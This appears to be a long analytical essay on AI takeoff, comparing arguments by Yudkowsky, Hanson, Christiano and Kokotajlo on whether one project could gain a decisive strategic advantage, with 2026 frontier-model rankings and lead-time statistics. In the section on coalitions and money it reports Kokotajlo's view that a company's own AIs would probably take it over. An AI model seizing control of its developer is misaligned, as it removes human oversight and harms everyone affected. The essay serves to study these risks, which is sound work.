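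The study's details give both sides some support. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired a shell six times higher than any earlier human-made object had gone, but achieved little militarily. That fits Christiano's view, since a jump on one measure need not be a jump in usefulness. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system often credited with starting the boom in deep learning, didn't qualify as a jump. But the first aeroplane that could cross the Atlantic non-stop was much faster than any ship, because planes had been getting faster for years before they had the range. Similarly, an AI could improve for years before it was able to do research on its own, and then be very good at research from the start.

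The participants also disagreed about the example of nuclear weapons. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that someone predicting the first atomic bomb should have studied nuclear physics rather than the record of other inventions. Shah replied that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. Yudkowsky does expect a comparable difference between the pattern-learning of current systems and deeper general intelligence.

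Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what investors can see. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that everyone would know the path to powerful AI and recognise its value. He thought a project might instead find what the investor Peter Thiel calls a "secret", an important truth that others could discover but haven't. He cited the world's poor preparation for COVID-19 as evidence that obvious gains go unclaimed. He also expected the most advanced prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale, and regulation to delay the use of weaker systems, which would leave followers with less to copy and less income.

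Whether there would be rivals depends mostly on timing. Yudkowsky grants that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before a great one, but says that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. He again cites the nuclear reactor, which behaves differently just below and just above its threshold. Competitors could study the mediocre AI, raise money and build their own if it were on the market for several years, but a week would be too short to help them.

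### Scoring the 2008 forecasts

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published in 2023, compares the predictions in the two men's collected debate with what had happened since. The reviewer used only that document to avoid cherry-picking forecasts, and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the following years. The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better" overall.

| Yudkowsky's position | Reviewer's verdict | Objections in the comments |
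|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, isn't a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky was right | One commenter still defends Cyc |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky looks right | One commenter thinks neither is close |
| AIs won't easily exchange learned content | Hanson was right | Several commenters would reverse this |
| One project's improvements won't help others much | Hanson was right | Some commenters would reverse this too |
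| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson was right | Commenters dispute how much each contributed |
| Human knowledge matters little with the right design | Unclear | One commenter gives this to Hanson |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Unclear, and perhaps never predicted | One commenter gives general designs to Yudkowsky |

#### Trade between systems

On trade, the reviewer notes that most of the field had adopted the transformer, and that developers reuse parts of trained models in other systems. Some had even combined two image-generating models by averaging their parameters. Commenters objected that averaging works only if the models share a starting point and early training, which separately developed models usually don't, and that companies mostly train new language models from scratch. These objections are persuasive about trading trained models but weaker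 about trading research methods, the kind of trade that matters most to Hanson's argument. A better transformer can help with language, speech and images at any company that learns how to build it.

One commenter thought the reviewer had misread Yudkowsky, who was concerned with an AI improving its own thinking. In today's systems that would mean changing the model's parameters, and a change that helps one model is generally useless in another. On this reading his forecast has held up, but a rival could still learn the method that produced the change.

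#### General or specialised systems

Yudkowsky did better on this subject than the overall verdict suggests. He later claimed that GPT-3, a single language model that could do many tasks, was closer to his view than to Hanson's. The reviewer couldn't find a clear 2008 prediction from Yudkowsky that simple designs would handle many tasks, but did find his argument that human-level AI would be general. Chatbots have made one of Hanson's suggestions look wrong. He had suggested in "Dreams of Autarky" that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation.

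Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right design. Developers now do something fairly close to this, but most of the data is human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. He was wrong about how developers would add that knowledge, since he had expected hand-built collections such as Cyc to be useful. General systems weaken his view that specialists must trade to make progress, although several companies can each build a general system.

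#### Compute and the number of projects

The reviewer didn't score any forecast about the number of serious projects, and the closest item is the one on compute. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. His small institute had been seeking money to build a self-improving AI. One commenter calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 44-fold. Another thought that even the 44-fold figure overstated the gains from better algorithms.

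This makes it less likely that a small project in a basement would win, but it doesn't show that there will be many large projects, because expensive hardware can keep competitors out. A commenter who favoured Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2023, technology companies with enough expertise could usually find the money to build something close to the best models, which supports Hanson here.

#### How far to trust the scores

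The reviewer says they skimmed parts of the 700-page book and may have missed important statements. The sample is small, and the two forecasts about sharing overlap because both depend on how similar AI designs became. The reviewer also says that someone who gave much more weight to Cyc could call the contest a draw. The result also depends on which forecasts are included. Hanson wrote in his response to Bostrom that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and including that forecast would have helped Yudkowsky.

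The verdict on shared methods is among the more reliable ones because it rests on visible changes in the field rather than a generous reading of either man. But it covers a period when people did nearly all the research and carried ideas between companies. Yudkowsky's central prediction concerns a later stage, when an AI makes most of the improvements itself, and the reviewer had no evidence from that stage.

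## The case that a leader among close rivals could still pull away

Hanson and Christiano expect a gradual, widely shared takeoff and see that as a reason to doubt that anyone would win alone. Kokotajlo assumes Christiano is right that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he puts the chance that one project or one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

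### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo compares the military strength of countries in different years using the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. He argues that no state dominated the world in this period because several were always near the front and kept one another in check.

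He infers that if a 30-year lead was enough then, a proportionally shorter lead would be enough when progress is faster. The lead needed would be three years if progress were 10 times as fast, and between three and four months if it were 100 times as fast.

His own scenario only partly meets this requirement. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. At 10 to 100 times that pace, however, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to equal 30 years.

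Readers also questioned the history. One argued that if the German army of 1939 had gone back to 1910, its tanks would have run out of fuel because the world at that time couldn't have supplied enough. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had far better weapons than its opponents but still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong about Germany and wasn't sure what Afghanistan implied for AI.

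Another reader objected that the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already a large part of the world. DeepMind, by contrast, spent roughly a billion dollars in 2019, about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents, so technology explains only part of his success. This history makes it plausible that a large state could dominate with a 30-year lead, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could.

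### Why the leader need not out-invent everyone else

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show why a project might win without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, which Hanson doubts any project could do. In the model, each project can use every public discovery plus the discoveries it has kept secret. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most knowledge, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. If it also makes discoveries slightly faster than the second-best project, its lead keeps growing.

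This works only if the leader can keep its secrets long enough. Kokotajlo argues that AI could speed up research 10 to 100 times without speeding up leaks nearly as much, because spies and disloyal employees would still be humans working in human institutions. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because people smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project does, and that the project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

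Kokotajlo defended this view again in 2025, in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. Like Bostrom, he expects secrets to be safer once AIs have replaced the human staff. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with clues such as the finished product. Kokotajlo was picturing followers that relied on human engineers or much weaker AIs to understand what a superintelligence had designed, while Davidson imagined followers with capable AIs of their own. Davidson agreed that in a very fast takeoff, a follower using AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow to catch up by copying. With a smaller gap, the follower would have better AI to copy with.

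Current security at AI laboratories is a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says security experts at major laboratories tell him that the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated the labs and could take anything it really wanted. Such theft would help one rival more than the rest, so it might produce two leaders rather than a crowded field.

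### The mistake about time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he had confused how far ahead the leader is in time with how many ideas ahead it is.

As a simplified example, suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, which gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If takeoff raises the follower's pace to 1,000 ideas a year and the gap stays at 300 ideas, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years without any theft.

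Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks dramatically.

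This undermines the inference that faster progress makes a shorter lead decisive. In the example, a leader needs to be three years ahead at ten times the old pace, and 0.3 years ahead at a hundred times the old pace. Both leads amount to 3,000 ideas, or 30 years of progress at the old pace. Speeding everyone up equally therefore doesn't bring the leader any closer to a decisive lead, because it still has to increase its advantage from 300 ideas to 3,000. When a reader suggested that dominance might depend on the gap in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo agreed that a model of this kind would probably be better.

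He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this size are reasonably common today. But he is no longer confident that the leader could keep one. Some forces could lengthen a lead. The best-known project attracts talent and investment, more users give it more data, and a large company can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. These forces would have to be very strong, though, to offset the automatic shortening. He estimates that keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

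His revised argument therefore relies on an uneven takeoff. If a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough. Whether it would be enough depends heavily on the pace. Suppose the leader makes and hides 30% of all new ideas, its closest rival makes and hides 10%, and the rest are public. The gap then grows each year by 20% of the field's output. Going from 300 ideas to 3,000 would take 13.5 years if the field produced 1,000 ideas a year, but only about 16 months if it produced 10,000. (The leader would do better than this if its secrets also sped up its own research.)

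Replying to a reader of the review, Kokotajlo wrote that the core argument of his original post now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely projects share a takeoff, the harder it is for one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in past economic revolutions, since spying wouldn't speed up as much as AI.

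### Coalitions, compute and money

Followers might unite against the leader and deny it their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking to one another. He also argued that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive strategic advantage.

Christiano disagreed in the comments. He expected a coalition to look much like today's world economy, in which companies pay to use one another's private technology. Like Hanson, he thought a project that refused to sell its technology would run short of money and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could still learn from what everyone else sold, unless the others enforced a nearly universal embargo. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength rather than one alliance against the leader.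 But that outcome would leave the leader with close rivals, as his critics predict.

Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on compute, energy and data than on rare insights. Kokotajlo asked whether the project with the most compute could therefore pull ahead for as long as its money lasted. Christiano replied that a project with more compute than all the others combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, and would be more like a coalition of states than a company. A project that only had more compute than any single competitor would need very large economies of scale to win.

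If compute matters most, a leader with more of it has an advantage that rivals can't copy, though secret ideas are worth less. Ideas are harder to protect than compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a breakthrough can help other laboratories even if its details stay secret, because they learn that it is possible and work harder to reproduce it.

Kokotajlo conceded the most about funding. In 2019 he noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and relied on its parent company's money, and he thought a leading project could do the same for about five years. One reader replied that if AI were making the economy grow very fast, at least a tenth of world output might go into AI research, and not even Google could keep up without earning money from its work. Kokotajlo agreed that investors rich enough to fund a project one year might be relatively poor a few years later.

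The same reader suggested that a company could sell AI services without revealing how they worked. Developers of closed models now do this, so a leader doesn't have to choose between revenue and secrecy, although customers can still learn something from a model's output. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could instead fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

Christiano accepted only one part of Kokotajlo's conclusion. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of other states and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he didn't think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied in his review that he was imagining a company that gained control of the US government through lobbying and activism, not by going to war with it. He thought the company's own AIs would probably have taken it over first.

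### How often one organisation has been three years ahead

Kokotajlo asked readers for examples of companies or research projects at least three years ahead of their closest competitors. He hoped for statistics, but readers offered individual cases. One proposed Google, and guessed that even a competitor with unlimited money would need more than three years to match its search engine and infrastructure. Another described Xerox's research centre PARC, which developed Ethernet and much of the modern desktop interface in the 1970s. PARC lost its lead once mass-produced computers gave everyone else good equipment.

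A third reader warned that it can be hard to tell a leader from an organisation pursuing something nobody else wants. NASA could claim a 50-year lead in sending people to the Moon, mainly because other countries saw too little value in doing it. These examples show that long leads exist, but not how common they are. Two of the six Cold War leads in Bostrom's table clearly exceeded three years, but states held them, not companies.

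In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) studied 46 major product innovations in American industry. The average time between a product's launch and the arrival of competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall largely to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms.

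Knowledge itself can spread sooner. Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and learned details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how ideas spread, and finds typical lags between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

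None of these studies measures a technological lead directly. A competitor may enter the market with a worse product, or understand the leader's product long before it can build an equally good one. Still, leads of one to several years seem common enough for Kokotajlo's starting point to be reasonable. But the time before competitors arrive has fallen over the long run, which is less favorable to his original argument because it suggests that leads can shorten considerably as knowledge becomes easier to transfer.

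Being first also doesn't guarantee lasting success. *Pioneer Advantage*, a historical study of about 500 brands in 50 product categories, found that almost half of market pioneers failed. The companies that became early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

Leads among AI companies have recently been shorter than Kokotajlo expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in 2025, imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leading American company. His forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project, later estimated the lead among the top American companies at about zero to two months. A two-month lead would match 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 180 times as fast as it was then, which is well above the top of Christiano's range.

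### What separates the three positions

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky and Bostrom that one project could become able to dominate all the others, and that a short lead can be decisive if progress is fast enough. But his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability or on incompatible designs. Like Hanson and Christiano, he allows for gradual progress with contributions from many projects. Since his correction, he also accepts that shared progress reduces the time by which the leader is ahead. But he gives more weight than Hanson and Christiano do to secrecy and to the possibility that one company will do a very large share of the research.

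The three positions therefore disagree about five things that evidence could help to settle.

| Disagreement | What would favour a single winner | What would favour several close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | The leader is many months ahead when takeoff begins | The leading projects are weeks apart |
| Entry | Few organisations can afford to compete | New projects keep reaching the frontier |
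| Copying | Secrets last while research speeds up | Followers copy advances nearly as fast as the leader makes them |
| Acceleration | The leader's AI mainly speeds up its own research | Most gains also speed up the followers |
| Response | The leader becomes unassailable before others react | Rivals and governments have time to stop it |

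## How many projects are at the frontier and how far apart they are

The number of leading projects partly determines whether they will be weeks or many months apart when takeoff begins. Differences in their quality and method matter more, because having many weak projects does little to shorten the front-runner's lead.

### Why the spread matters more than the count

Suppose each project reaches self-improving AI on a date drawn independently from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. About two thirds of the dates fall within one standard deviation, $s$, of the average. The expected gap between the first project and the second is then a multiple of $s$ that shrinks slowly as the number of projects grows.

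| Number of projects | Expected gap | Gap if $s$ is 12 months | Gap if $s$ is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.13s$ | 13.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 5 | $0.67s$ | 8.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 10 | $0.54s$ | 6.5 months | 1.6 months |
| 20 | $0.46s$ | 5.5 months | 1.4 months |

Going from two projects to twenty cuts the expected gap between the first two to finish by about 60%. Reducing the spread in finish times from a year to three months cuts that gap by 75%, however many projects there are. Two projects with a three-month spread would on average finish closer together than the first two of twenty projects with a one-year spread.

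These are averages, and the gap in a single race can be very different. With two projects, the gap has about a one in nine chance of being more than twice its expected size.

Extra projects matter only if they have some chance of coming first or second. Suppose two strong projects have a spread of six months, so the expected gap between them is about seven months. Adding eighteen weak projects that will probably arrive five years later leaves the gap at about seven months.

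Shared methods also shrink the gap by making the projects' dates move together. If a published training technique brings every project's date forward by half a year, the order of the projects and the gaps between them stay the same. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance in dates comes from causes that affect all projects equally, the expected gap is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure in the table. With $\rho = 0.75$, the gap is half as long. Hanson expects projects to settle on common designs, which implies a high $\rho$, while Yudkowsky expects incompatible designs, which implies a low one.

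The bell curve also makes extreme dates very rare. If one project could find a breakthrough that put it years ahead, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, the expected gap would exceed these figures.

### Early counts of AI projects

Early surveys of the field did little more than count projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Baum called 45 a lower bound because he relied on openly published information and might have missed some projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added many that the first survey had missed, and also gave its total as a lower bound. The difference between the two totals therefore doesn't show how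 fast the field grew between the surveys.

Most of these projects were never near the frontier. The surveys counted projects by what they were trying to build, not by how well their systems worked, so a small academic group and a large company each counted as one. The surveys therefore list organisations that might have been rivals if their approach had worked.

Results on common tests narrow the list a great deal, because staying near the front of the field has been much harder than entering it. Epoch AI has scored language models released since January 2023 by about 25 developers. Several of the early developers, including Stability AI, Salesforce, Databricks, Baichuan and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, have no scored model after May 2024.

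### The field in late 2026

The table below gives each project's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. Epoch set the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The lag is the time between the release of a project's best model and the earliest release of any model that scored at least as high.

The last column comes from a separate index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which it published on 27 October. (Its announcement gave no score for the projects marked with a dash.)

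| Project | Country | Best ECI score | Lag at release | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 162.5 | None | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | 161.7 | None | 57 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 4 months | 46 |
| Google | United States | 157.1 | 5 months | 50 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5 months | – |
| xAI | United States | 156.2 | 6 months | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 6 months | 32 |
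| Meta | United States | 155.2 | 6 months | – |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 7 months | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | 150.2 | 9 months | – |
| Mistral | France | 142.5 | 16 months | – |

On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the end of the summer. Their best scores differ by 0.8 points, and Epoch's 90% confidence interval for each is about six points wide. Six more projects, three American and three Chinese, were four to six months behind. Mistral is the only European developer with a 2026 model in Epoch's data, and it was more than a year behind. (Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but Epoch counts it as American.)

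The lags are rough estimates. DeepSeek's best model scored 0.1 points more than a model that OpenAI released in December 2025. If DeepSeek's model had scored 0.2 points less, its lag would be eight months instead of six.

Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. By that rule of thumb, Moonshot's best model could handle tasks about half as long as Anthropic's best model.

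The number of near rivals among these projects depends on $T$, the time the leader needs to become unassailable. Suppose Anthropic had begun its takeoff in September 2026 and the lags in the table were accurate for AI research. With a $T$ of two months, its only near rival would have been OpenAI, but with a $T$ of eight months, it would have had eight near rivals.

The order changed quickly in the autumn. In late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Google then announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the model took first place with 59 points, one ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and nine ahead of Meta's best model. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber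 Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it with 65.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts it as the third American flagship in ten days. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable 5.2 kept first place at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62.

### How often the lead changes hands

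No model has stayed on top for long since GPT-4, which led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes in the lead, according to an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at just over three months.

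The seven-week figure makes the race between companies look closer than it is, because it treats two models from the same company as different leaders. By the dates in Epoch AI's data, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. Five of the 12 changes since September 2024 did so.

OpenAI led for almost all of the 21 months from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5. Google interrupted OpenAI's lead twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days late that year. A company can therefore stay ahead for a long time by releasing a better model before its rivals do, even if its individual models rarely lead for as long as three months.

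OpenAI's margin during those months was usually small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a model that scored 156.2 and Anthropic released one that scored 155.0. The margin was widest in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7 and the best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Google took just over three months to pass o1. The widest margin of 2026 came in April, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Anthropic's best model was at 155.9. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that 5.8-point gap looks like a lead of about five months.

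OpenAI had a five-month lead in April, which Anthropic closed in 47 days. Models improve in jumps, and a model that Anthropic released in June was very probably well advanced in April, so the five-month lead was mainly between publicly released models. Measured by how long Anthropic took to catch up, OpenAI's lead in April was about a month and a half. That is within the zero to two months that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated for the top American companies.

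The bell-curve illustration gives a similar gap. If OpenAI's lag is zero and Anthropic's is 1.5 months, the lags of the top eight projects have a standard deviation $s$ of about 2.3 months. With eight projects, the expected gap between the top two is $0.57s$, or 1.3 months. The match is partly luck, because the real lags form two clusters rather than a bell curve and the result depends on how many projects are included. Adding Mistral, for example, would increase the standard deviation without changing the gap between the leaders.

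### Open-weight and Chinese models

Open-weight models limit how far behind the frontier a well-funded project needs to be. Epoch AI found that the best of them lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The figure depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. That is a generous test, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

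The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months, which is similar to the stricter figure. So six or seven months is the better figure for a best guess of the lag, and the lower figure is better for judging whether an open-weight project could plausibly match the leader's model from four months ago.

Chinese projects have trailed by about as much. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Moonshot's four-month lag in July 2026 matches the shortest gap in that earlier record. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight and Chinese lags partly measure the same projects and aren't independent evidence that followers are half a year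 behind.

The seven-month average is also a poor guide to the gap when takeoff begins. A leader that needed a year to become unassailable would have had no near Chinese rival if takeoff had begun when the gap was 14 months, but if it had begun when the gap was four months, the nearest Chinese project would have had eight months to respond.

### What public rankings miss

None of these comparisons covers unreleased models, and Epoch notes that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

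Holding models back distorts the lead only if some projects do it for longer than others. If $h$ is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

$$L_{\text{true}} = L_{\text{public}} + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{follower}}$$

Public rankings probably understate the leader's lead more often than they overstate it, because a leader with a dangerous model has more reason to delay release than a follower whose model adds nothing new. Suppose the leader releases a model and a follower releases an equally good one two months later. If the leader had held its model back for four months and the follower for one, the true lead is five months. If both had waited equally long, the true lead is two months, the same as the public one.

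Release dates can also mislead about which project is ahead. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index while Google was offering it only to cybersecurity defenders. Fable 5.2 later displaced it, yet TecAdmin dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November and Carbon's to 10 November. Google's place in the September table can mislead in a similar way. Its best-scoring model there was from its Flash line, which is smaller and cheaper than a flagship, and Tom's Hardware describes Google's releases as irregular for much of the year. Google may have caught up suddenly in the autumn, or it may have been close all along without a flagship on the market.

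#### Tuning to the tests

Developers can train a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap is wider than Epoch's index suggests.

Artificial Analysis's October revision of its index fits that suspicion. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version, but is 12 points behind in version 5, where tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the score. The model 12 points behind is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models available to download were 26 points behind.

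Besides private questions, version 5 has harder tests, which spread all the models out and may also have widened the open-weight gap. For example, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29, even though hiding the questions doesn't favor either setting. The open-weight gap grew fourfold, so harder tests probably explain only part of the increase.

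#### Tests that have become too easy

A test can no longer separate the best models when they all answer nearly every question correctly. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for this reason in September 2026.

Including easy questions in a test can shrink the measured gap between models. On a physics test called CritPt, Artificial Analysis left out 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models also solved the 30 easy questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, a gap of about 6 points.

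#### Scores that move after release

Scores on the Epoch index also change when Epoch adds results, because it estimates all the scores jointly. In its data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1. By September their scores were 161.7 and 152.6, although neither company had changed its model. The gap had grown from about 4 points to 9, and the increase is equivalent to about four months of progress at the usual rate.

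A model's score also depends on how much computing it uses. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for about ten times the cost per task. That 23-point range is almost twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol comes within three points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost. A project running thousands of AI researchers at once might well prefer the slightly weaker model, in which case a ranking by maximum score would put the less useful model first.

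#### General ability and research ability

Five developers each have a model that leads at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index, so a project's rank depends on the skill tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first, with 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment, it scores 34% and GPT-6 Astra scores 63%. The best model with downloadable weights scores 13%.

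Scientific research is closer to what an AI would have to do in a self-improvement loop, and the followers look considerably weaker at it than their overall scores suggest. But the 70 tasks come from science in general and don't test whether a model can design a better way to train its successor. The results give reason to doubt that the half-year lags apply to AI research, but they don't provide an estimate of the lag there.

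### What would settle the true gap

The missing evidence is a comparison of each project's best internal model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that could help. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word, part of a word or symbol), the model gives a probability $p$ to the one that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average over all $N$ tokens:

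$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

Lower values are better. Developers can take this measurement on a model that has finished only its first stage of training, so they could compare systems long before release.

OpenAI published its models' scores on a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent milestone about 0.76, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent milestone.

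In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. They left out an internal model that is included in the data.

This change of pace makes it harder to turn a gap in perplexity into a lead in time, because the lead depends on how fast the follower improves. If a rival's best model were 0.02 behind OpenAI's, the rival would close that gap in about seven weeks at OpenAI's recent pace, but would need almost eleven months at the old pace. The Hindustan Times notes that no comparable figures from other laboratories are available.

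Even with such figures, the comparison would have problems. Mint's *Explained* summarises several that Pachocki himself lists. Developers train on different mixtures of data and measure perplexity on different samples. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, and it leaves out the large gains that models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity can only fall so far, and nobody knows where that limit is. Near it, a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

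Developers also split text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages aren't comparable. Measuring per character would fix this. The comparison would also need a neutral sample of text, since OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, which seems about right. Perplexity could help show whether a rival had fallen far behind in the first stage of training, but we could conclude very little from a small difference.

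A better test would give every project's strongest internal model the same private set of AI research tasks, on the same day and with the same amount of compute. The tasks would need to be hard enough that no model could finish most of them. An outside organisation would need to run the test, and METR has already examined some models before their release. One round would measure only the capability gap. To measure the lead, the testers would have to repeat the test every month or so and record how long each follower took to reach the leader's earlier level.

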